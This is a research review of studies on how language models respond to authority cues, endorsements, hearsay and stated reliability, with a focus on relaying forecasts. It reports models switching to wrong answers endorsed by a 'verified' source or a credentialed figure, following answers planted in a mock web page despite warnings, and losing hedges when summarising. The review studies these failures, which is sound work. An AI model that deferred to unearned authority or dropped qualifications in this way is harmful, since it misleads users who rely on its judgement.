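Firmer wording also flipped more answers. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified" had the most, although the two wordings in between didn't always fall in the expected order.

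Following such a note is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, a verified source gives the only other possible answer, and verified sources are right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source's answer is correct rises from 10% to 68%, so the model should switch. But anyone can write "verified", and the models had no evidence that the label was deserved.

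When a prediction is described as "verified", the word can only mean that the commentator made it. An assistant that responded to the word in a forecast as most of these models did in trivia would mistake confirmation of the quotation for a sign that the prediction is correct.

### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

Developers increasingly train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. To test whether deference to sources is the same tendency, Kumar and Chopra compared the verified-source note with a user's message, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer.

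The source's note raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, compared with one point for the user's claim. The note raised GPT-5.4's rate by 35 points, while the user's claim slightly reduced it. The difference was much smaller in some open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, where the user's claim had 85% of the note's effect. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the user was only "pretty sure" and hedged claims have less effect whoever makes them.

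Kumar and Chopra therefore also examined the open-weight models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as a model processes it. They recorded the activations for questions with and without the wrong source's note, and took the average difference. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they called the source direction. They found a user direction in the same way, from questions with and without the user's claim.

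They then removed one direction at a time while the model was answering. If *h* is the model's activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*. If deferring to sources and agreeing with users were the same process, removing either direction should reduce both about equally. The table shows the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

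| Model | Direction removed | When a source gave the answer | When the user gave the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three model families, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11 points. The two directions are most clearly separate in GPT-OSS, where removing the source direction made the model slightly more likely to agree with the user. They are only partly separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

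As a control, the researchers removed a direction for the model's general role as an assistant, which had almost no effect in these three models. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so they drew no conclusion about that model. In Google's Gemma-4, such interventions didn't reliably change the answers, although the verified-source note flipped 63% of them.

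The source and user directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder depends on who endorsed it. They present this as an interpretation because they didn't isolate the shared part.

Another experiment supports the distinction without relying on the hedged wording. The prompt named the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user" and quoted the same claim. The researchers took the difference between the source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and used the rest to push the model's activations from source towards user. With the text unchanged, this closed 55% to 61% of the gap between agreement with sources and with users. Pushing in the opposite direction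 made the models agree more with users. Some of the gap may still reflect the word "expert", which was applied only to the source.

An assistant may resist a user who insists that a recession is certain, yet accept the same claim from a column it finds in a search. A developer who tests only how the assistant responds to insistent users would miss this problem.

### Stated expertise

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added a line endorsing one answer without giving reasons, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B", and varied the endorser's rank across four levels in each field. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without the added line. The table shows how that figure changed with the line, in percentage points.

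| Who endorsed the answer | Endorsed answer correct | Endorsed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's endorsement had by far the largest effect in both directions. When a first-year student endorsed the correct answer, the model became less accurate, as if the student's support were evidence against that answer.

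Mammen and colleagues call this pattern authority bias, but whether it is a fault depends on how often physicians are right. If they are right 90% of the time, a model that responds as in the table gains 0.9 × 38.1 − 0.1 × 35.6, or about 31 points, so following physicians on medical questions would be sensible. Deferring to credentials on political forecasts would be much harder to defend, since forecasters' education and experience made no significant difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study.

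The pattern also wasn't universal. On the mathematics questions, three models scored 3 to 19 points higher with a wrong endorsement of any rank than with none, but their unaided scores of 18% to 30% were close to guessing. The four reasoning models among the 11, which normally work through a problem before answering, were about as susceptible as the others. That is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the researchers measured the probability of each answer letter instead of letting the models write out their reasoning. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) later found the same response to rank in three small models, and step-by-step reasoning only partly reversed it.

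In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five models accepted wrong claims more often when several authorities endorsed them than when only one did. They also accepted them more often when the claim came after the question, where search results usually appear in a conversation.

Users' claims about their own expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with them in *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions where the user gave a wrong answer. On average, the models agreed with the user 64% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed any model's rate by at most 4.4 points.

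Wang and colleagues also found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe". This seems to contradict the finding that sources influence models more than users do, but that may be because an unnamed "they" lacks the standing of a "verified source". The seven models were also older, and newer ones may have had more training against agreeing with users.

### Where the source made little difference

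Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with the names of 132 real news outlets. They asked questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. After the model answered, they told it that one of the outlets had given a figure, which was often wrong, and asked again. The size of the model's revision correlated at only 0.07 with the outlet's popularity, and even less with its reliability.

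The models changed their answers in just over half of the trials, but by about the same amount whichever outlet the researchers named. For two models, the researchers also said that a web search had verified the outlet's statement, or presented the statement as a retrieved snippet. Neither made those models distinguish better between outlets.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, also report that the publisher's name made no difference to how far an article moved the predictions of three small forecasting systems.

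Even a source with no name or standing can influence a model nearly as much as an established fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) described everyday scenes to models and asked for the probability of a statement about each scene. He then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In his example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

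Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the sentence moved the probability by an average of 16 to 29 points when it was presented as something the model had "learned". Presenting it as something "someone said" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the combinations. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the movement fell by about a fifth, from 25.3 points to 19.9. That model discounted hearsay mainly when it counted against the statement. Opposing evidence lowered the probability by 24.7 points as fact and 16.5 as hearsay, while supporting evidence raised it by 25.9 points as fact and 23.3 as hearsay.

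How much to discount such reports depends on how often they are true, which Jhang doesn't claim to know. Assistants face the same problem when a columnist reports evidence for a forecast, such as a fall in a freight company's orders.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the amount of other information the model had. In the experiments by Kumar and Chopra and by Mammen and colleagues, a single line named an answer without giving reasons, so the speaker's standing was the only sign of whether to believe it. A news article contains events, figures and quotations, which can easily outweigh the publisher's name. The forecasting systems also condensed each article into bullet points before producing a probability, so the publisher's name may not have reached the final step.

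The contrasts between sources also differed in size, since a physician and a first-year student are much further apart in standing than two news outlets are. Schuster and colleagues did find that a newspaper's popularity had an effect, but they stated each newspaper's circulation and made the model choose between two of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed one outlet at a time and relied on the model to recall how popular it was. A slight preference can settle a choice between two equally plausible claims but may hardly affect how the model revises its own answer.

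Models may also respond more to a source when the claim leaves room for doubt. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked four models about 12 health claims and then presented a counterclaim. They varied the source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The models barely changed their answers on clearly false claims, but changed them more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone made their answers change more.

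The trivia results seem to contradict this, because the verified-source note flipped answers that models had got right. But some of those answers may have been lucky or hesitant, and Kumar and Chopra's flip rates don't separate them from firm knowledge. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences between models. The same wording flipped 88% of one model's correct answers and 0.6% of another's, so no single figure describes how language models respond to authority.

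### From settled facts to predictions

Most of these tests use questions with settled answers, so applying their results to predictions is an inference. The effect of a source's name and standing could be larger for predictions, because a model can't recall whether there was a recession in 2027 the way it may recall who won an election in 1992. In this respect, forecasting questions are more like the fictional facts used by Schuster and colleagues, where a source's standing clearly mattered. But the effect could also be smaller if an assistant researches the forecast and finds base rates, market prices and detailed articles to rely on.

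Lu and Zhang's result is the most direct evidence here because they used real forecasting questions. But they varied publishers, not pundits, and their systems ran on models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A closer test would give a current assistant the same recession column, once under a famous commentator's name and once under an unknown one's, and compare the probabilities it gives.

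If the results from trivia and fictional facts carry over to predictions, the invented commentator's fame, his use of the word "certain", and each website that repeats his column would lead a model to give his prediction more weight, even if most of his earlier predictions had failed.

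## How language models respond to evidence of a source's reliability

Besides a source's name and title, an assistant may know how the source arrived at a forecast and how often the source was right before. Experiments that identify sources only by a label can't show whether models use such evidence well. For example, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed some answers to experts, but whether those answers were correct was left to chance. The experiment could therefore measure how models respond to the word "expert", but not whether they can learn who is reliable.

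### The look of rigour

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check the statistics a source reports. They showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting figures, and asked for a single estimate. In one scenario, an investment team wants to know what share of a technology company's customers stay with it. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report puts it at 82%, an executive at one of the customers says 80%, and the team's own analyst says 49%.

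The researchers varied how the analyst presented this figure. In one version, he gave only the number. In another, he also described suitable methods, based on 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, and gave a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation in the sample) of 46% to 52%. A third version had the same methods but an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow for 2,400 accounts, which would give one about four points wide. An interval of 0.06 points would take roughly 11 million accounts.

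To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers used a source preference index:

source preference index = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the mean of the other three. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts his figure scores 1. In the example, the analyst's figure is 49% and the other three average 82.3%, so a model that answers 55% scores (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or 0.82.

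When the analyst was alone in his view, adding methods and valid statistics to his bare claim raised the index by 0.45 on average. Adding methods and impossible statistics raised it almost as much. Valid statistics raised the index somewhat more than a description of the methods alone, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that extra increase. A careful reader would give the impossible statistics no weight, since an impossible interval is no better than no interval and may be a reason to doubt the analyst.

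The analyst may still have deserved some weight, because he could have miscalculated the interval and still had the best data in the thread, where one of the other sources is a partner's guess. That would justify giving him as much weight as an analyst who described his methods and reported no interval, but not more.

When the analyst used technical language to describe methods that didn't suit the task, he influenced the models hardly more than when he made a bare claim. The models could therefore tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones, which is useful because forecasters' methods are some guide to how accurate they are. An assistant still has to check whether the numbers fit the methods.

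### Spotting a flaw and using it

The models could often find the flaw when that was their only task. Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked them to act as statistical reviewers and look for problems. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In a public health scenario, where a correlation was too high for such noisy data, five of the six identified the flaw at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time.

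A marketing scenario was much harder. An experiment had divided 14 regions into two groups of seven, which can be done in 3,432 ways. The smallest possible p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if the advertising had no effect) was therefore 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. The models noticed the error at most 23% of the time. They probably trusted the number because they didn't know it was impossible.

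The retention scenario is better evidence that the models have an ability they don't use. Researchers could read the reasoning of five models. In the thread, that reasoning included doubts about the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and the models still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those cases. The reasoning of OLMo 3.1, an open-weight model, included the possibility that the precision came from "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant, but its answer adopted the analyst's figure in full.

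Claude Opus 4.5 was more careful when asked about the sources themselves. When asked which source it would rely on most for the retention figure, it chose the analyst 98% of the time if his statistics were valid and 52% of the time if they were impossible. When asked which it would rely on least, it never chose him if his statistics were valid and chose him 31% of the time if they were impossible.

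Some versions of the thread also included remarks about a source's interests or past performance. In the public health scenario, for instance, an epidemiologist sometimes added that her model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before official surveillance detected it. These remarks changed the index by only 0.02 on average. This doesn't show that track records had no effect, because the average combines remarks about successes, which should raise trust, with remarks about failures and conflicts of interest, which should lower it.

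### Why asking for checks also lowered trust in good evidence

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. The first, a general request to evaluate all sources critically, made little difference. The second was an instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as a confidence interval too narrow for the sample size. The table shows the index for valid statistics, followed by the index for impossible ones.

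| Model | No added prompt | "Verify" prompt | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

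The "verify" prompt lowered trust in valid statistics in every model. In Sonnet it lowered the index by 0.17 for valid statistics and 0.15 for impossible ones, so it reduced trust in both without helping the model tell them apart. One likely reason is that models treat a request to look for problems as evidence that there are some. All six models had also criticised every valid claim they reviewed.

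The open-weight models' activations suggest another reason. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell impossible statistics from valid ones in one scenario, then tested them on another. When the claim stood alone, the classifiers scored 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but in the thread they scored only 0.52 and 0.56. Classifiers for suitable and unsuitable methods still scored 0.83 and 0.92 in the thread. If a model doesn't represent which numbers are bad while it combines the sources, a prompt can only change how much it relies on numbers in general. However, the classifiers could have missed a more complicated signal, and Pradhan and Goley examined only these two models.

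Pradhan and Goley's checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, so their conclusion that their prompts produced "blanket skepticism" is a little too harsh as a description of the checklist. In GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with little loss of trust in valid statistics. But the checklist made Sonnet much less likely to use good evidence, and made Qwen and OLMo trust the impossible statistics more. Whoever writes the checklist also has to know in advance which flaws to list.

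It is sometimes easy to check whether the data support a forecast's claimed precision. Suppose a columnist writes that a model built on data since 1980 puts the chance of a recession at 93.7%, give or take a tenth of a point. The data contain only six recessions. Even the simple yearly frequency, 13%, has a standard error of about five points, so the claimed precision can't come from the data.

### Telling a model how often a source is right

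The most direct evidence of a source's reliability is its accuracy rate. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, exam questions with four options. The prompt included a predictor's answer and the probability that the predictor was correct. It also said that, when wrong, the predictor chose at random among the three incorrect options. In a related test, the models followed answers attributed to the user's dog.

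Bayes' rule determines how far the model should move. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r*. If D is correct, the predictor chooses D with probability *r*. If another option is correct, the predictor makes a mistake with probability 1 − *r* and picks D in a third of those cases, so it chooses D with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3*r*/(1 − *r*). The log-odds of D should therefore change by

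log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

At *r* = 25% the predictor is only guessing, the ratio is 1, and its answer should have no effect. A predictor that is right 95% of the time should raise the log-odds of the option it chooses by 4.04, which takes a probability of 50% to 98%. One that is right 5% of the time does worse than guessing, so its choice of D is evidence against D. It should lower the log-odds of D by 1.85, which takes a probability of 50% to 14%.

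The next table compares this benchmark with the models' average changes. It also gives the accuracy that would have justified each change, found by solving the formula for *r*.

| Stated accuracy | Change by Bayes' rule | Qwen's change | Accuracy that would justify it | Gemma's change | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 71% | 1.72 | 65% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 81% | 1.52 | 60% |
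| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 83% | 1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 86% | 1.61 | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 90% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 95% | 1.91 | 69% |
| 100% | ∞ | 4.41 | 96% | 2.10 | 73% |

As the predictor's accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the benchmark rises by 5.89, but Qwen's response rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models moved strongly towards the suggestions of a predictor that was guessing, as if it were right 83% or 62% of the time. They even moved towards those of a predictor that was always wrong. Gemma responded to the suggestion but made little use of the accuracy figure. It didn't simply trust sources too much, since it also gave too little weight to a predictor that was right 95% of the time.

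Part of this could be reasonable doubt about the accuracy stated in the prompt, since passing on an answer may suggest that the person thinks it is right. Also, 200 sampled answers per question are too few to measure very large changes in log-odds. But this limit doesn't affect the results for bad predictors, where the models moved in the wrong direction.

The models could move away from an answer when the prompt rejected it outright. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was not D, the log-odds of D fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. To use a 5% accuracy rate in the same way, the models would have had to infer that a bad predictor's choice is evidence against that choice.

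Warnings reduced the influence of a suggested answer but did not eliminate it. When Guo and colleagues attributed the answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", its log-odds still rose by 0.44 in both models. In another test, they placed a professor's answer in a mock web page, and its log-odds rose by 3.6 in Gemma and 3.7 in Qwen. A warning not to rely on the page reduced these increases to 2.1 and 1.7, which still multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 8 in Gemma and 5.5 in Qwen.

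### How training could reward following hints

Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose that a developer's training process gives a model a reward *R* whenever it chooses the suggested answer, perhaps because people tend to rate agreement highly. Such training usually includes a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The best the model can do is then

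new odds of the suggested answer = old odds × e^(*R*/*β*)

This adds *R*/*β* to the log-odds, regardless of who made the suggestion. With *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, it multiplies the odds by 5.3. A model that originally ignored a predictor who was guessing, and gave the predictor's choice a 25% chance, would now give that choice a 64% chance.

To test whether training has this effect, the researchers built a small artificial model with two sources of hints. One source carried no information, and the other was right about 47.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They first taught the model to respond correctly to both, then rewarded it equally for following either. The model began to follow the useless source, although it still followed the better one more.

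Training also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, so the researchers divided its final response into

Δ = *A* + *B* − *C*

where *A* is the original response to the hint, *B* is what training added on questions with the hint, and *C* is how much training changed the probability of the same answer without the hint. *C* is the same for every source, because it comes from a prompt that mentions none.

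This could explain why Qwen and Gemma followed a guessing predictor, but it doesn't fully explain why they responded so little to its stated accuracy. If the original response *A* had matched Bayes' rule and *B* had been the same for every source, the final response would have been too high at every stated accuracy, but it would still have risen by 5.89 between 5% and 95%. Either the models already made poor use of accuracy rates, or training favoured the bad sources more than the good ones. Guo and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no earlier versions of the two models, and they don't claim that rewards of this kind caused the behaviour.

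### A source with a forecasting record

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used evidence closer to a pundit's track record. They told models that a source's reports on earlier forecasting tasks had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. The source then gave a probability that a coin would land heads. Afterwards, the models saw 16 new tosses, which sometimes contradicted the source.

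The right response depends on what a source knows when it is wrong. Li and colleagues assume that a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise has no information, so that heads has a 50% chance. If the source reports *s*, the model should then answer

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5

For a report of 75%, this gives 74% for the better source and 64% for the worse one. The model should then use the tosses to reassess the source itself. If 12 of the 16 are heads, the chance that the worse source was right rises from 55% to 82%. If only four are heads, it falls below 0.1%, and the model should rely on the tosses rather than the report.

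Of the six models in this test (8 to 32 billion parameters), only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less reliable source from the start and abandoned it more readily once tosses contradicted it. On a scale where 1 means that estimates move point for point with a source's report, the model scored 0.99 for the better source and 0.82 for the worse one. The ideal scores are 0.95 and 0.55, so the gap between the two was too small. After 16 tosses, the better source kept 83% of its influence and the worse one 45%. Gemma-3-27B followed both sources completely at first, and Llama-3.1-8B did not use the accuracy rates at either stage.

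The wording of the question also mattered, even when the correct answer was the same. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, Qwen3-8B didn't discount the worse source at first. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it followed the worse source at 0.60 and the better one at 1.11.

Li and colleagues also used coins to test whether models give a longer record more weight. They gave models a summary of earlier tosses, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses carried the same weight as the summary. A summary of 64 tosses should carry eight times the weight of a summary of eight, but in the three smallest models it carried 0.7 to 3.5 times the weight, depending on the model and the question.

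Larger models weren't reliably better at weighing evidence. Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. But when three of these models wrote out their reasoning first, they added up the old and new counts and gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64. These tests were about coins, but they suggest that an assistant should add up a forecaster's hits and misses in writing before it judges the record.

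### Models that decide well when the rules are explicit

Chu and Huang (2026) provide the strongest evidence that models can use reliability information, in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or pay for a backup. Every prompt states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate which choice has the lowest expected cost.

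In one scenario, the partner must do a job in field X, then one in field Y, then a last one in X. It has a 70% chance of being good at each field, and it succeeds 90% of the time in a field it is good at and 30% of the time in one it is bad at. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting its ability in X, with good and bad equally likely. A failure on the last job costs 12, and a backup that guarantees success costs 3.5.

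If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The software change lowers that to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 72.5%. Its chance of succeeding at the last job is then 73.5%, so relying on it has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the backup's. If it fails at the first job, the same calculation gives an expected cost of 5.88, more than the backup's. The job in Y should make no difference, because the scenario treats ability in X and Y as independent, whereas forecasters' skill in different subjects is not.

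OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%:

| Model | Single decisions correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% |
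| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% |

The last column makes the weaker models look worse than they are, because a model that gets 85% of decisions right would get all three right only 61% of the time if its errors were independent. Chu and Huang also counted an unreadable reply as an error and ended the scenario there, so DeepSeek and Qwen lost many decisions.

Most of the models responded to changes in a partner's record. In 36 pairs of cases, the researchers changed the partner's history or the rules behind it and checked whether the model changed its decision when it should. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek did so in every pair, but they sometimes chose the wrong action. For example, after a partner passed a quality check, Gemini and Sonnet paid for a stricter contract when the ordinary one would have been cheaper on average. They also bought checks that couldn't affect their later decisions. Sonnet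 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where skipping it was best.

### Size, rules or the task

GPT-5.6 Sol's results look very different from those of the two models that followed a predictor known to be always wrong. Size may explain the difference, since those two models are tiny by current standards, with about two billion active parameters each. But the developers of the commercial models don't publish their sizes, and the tasks and training also differed. Greater capability may be necessary for good judgement about sources, but it isn't enough, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are far more capable than the small models and still gave extra weight to impossible statistics.

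Explicit rules can't be the whole explanation either. Guo and colleagues told their models exactly how often the predictor was right and how it made mistakes, which is all Bayes' rule requires. The rules in Chu and Huang's scenarios were much more complicated, yet even the weakest model they tested chose correctly about 80% of the time.

The task clearly affects how models treat a source's reliability. Chu and Huang asked models to decide whether to rely on a partner, so the models could hardly answer without considering the partner's reliability. In the exam questions and the message threads, models had to answer a question about something else, and the source's reliability mattered only for answering it. Pradhan and Goley provide the cleanest comparison, because the same models that spotted an impossible interval when they reviewed it alone trusted it in a thread, and size can't explain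 a difference within one model. To measure how much size and training also contribute, researchers could give GPT-5.6 Sol the exam questions with the unreliable predictor and give the small models Chu and Huang's scenarios.

A user who asks whether there will be a recession is also asking about the event, not the commentators. An assistant might therefore do better if it assessed each commentator in a separate step before estimating the probability of a recession. Chu and Huang tested part of this idea in 24 scenarios by giving models the exact probability that the partner was good. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. These models still had trouble using a correct assessment of the source when they were given one.

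## How to word and attribute a prediction

Suppose an economist writes in a column dated November 10, 2026, that the United States will probably have a recession by the end of 2027 if the Federal Reserve raises interest rates this winter. An assistant that finds the column could tell a user, "Experts expect a US recession." That sentence leaves out the word "probably", the condition about interest rates and both dates, and it attributes one economist's forecast to several experts. If another website then mentions "the coming recession", it presents her forecast as a fact.

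Leaving out a prediction's condition can by itself reverse the message. Suppose an economist thinks the chance of a recession is 60% if the Fed raises rates and 12% if it doesn't, and she puts the chance of a rise at 25%. Her overall probability of a recession is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 12%, or 24%. If an assistant leaves out the condition and reports that she expects a recession, it misleads the user, because she thinks a recession is unlikely.

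Omitting the date of a prediction can make an expired forecast seem current. If a columnist predicted in November 2025 that a recession would begin "within 12 months", the forecast had expired by December 2026. An assistant that repeats the phrase that month without the original date implies that the forecast runs until December 2027.

Such losses build up as a forecast passes from a column to a news story to a summary. Suppose each retelling has an independent 90% chance of keeping each of five details: the author, the date, the hedge, the condition and the deadline. The chance that all five survive is 59% after one retelling and 21% after three. An assistant that can open the original column should therefore use that rather than an article about it.

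### How often assistants distort what they report

The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) measured errors of this kind in answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists checked 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Assistants often cited a page that didn't contain the claim, or gave no source. In 6% of answers, the assistant seriously blurred opinion and fact. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes.

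Few of the questions were about the future, but one shows how an assistant can drop the probability from a forecast. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey used a model to estimate a 35% chance that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the Survey had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000". Perplexity gave the range and added that officials hadn't confirmed the figures, as if they were a death count rather than an early model estimate.

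Other answers attributed statements to the wrong source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of how climate change raised the risk of fires in Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported on the criticism. An assistant that makes this mistake with a forecast would attribute an economist's prediction to the newspaper that printed it.

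Copilot also turned opinion into fact when it drew on an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, stating in its own voice that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. It left out that researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, so the correct share was 25 out of 29, or 86%. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT each gave an answer that treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might still happen.

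There is reason for some caution about the 45% figure. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of 18% for the other three assistants. This may be partly because the journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. The share of answers with a significant problem also ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, perhaps partly because some graders were stricter than others. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants use their content.

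The assistants have also changed since then. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but those figures come from tests of models that are now well over a year old. The BBC's own tests had already shown signs of improvement. The share of answers that seriously blurred opinion and fact fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% about six months later, though the tests covered only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

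### How summaries lose their hedges

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked more closely at lost qualifications. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and counted three kinds of change: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about 75% of patients became one about "patients"; stating a past result as a present-tense truth; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

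A forecast can undergo all three changes. "A 30% chance of recession" can lose its number and become "recession looms", one person's past view ("she expected in November") can become a general current one ("economists expect"), and a prediction can become advice to sell shares. Dropping a quantity was the most common change in the study, which suggests that probabilities are at risk of being left out.

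Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader kinds of conclusion. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, 65 did. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. A general instruction to be accurate therefore doesn't reliably preserve hedges. Asking for specific details, such as the original probability and the deadline, might work better, but the study didn't test that.

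For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same articles. The share of abstracts with broad conclusions rose by at most 20 percentage points for Claude models, but by about 70 for Llama 3.3. Broad conclusions can be correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified them. This limitation matters less when an assistant reports a prediction, because its task is to convey what the forecaster claimed.

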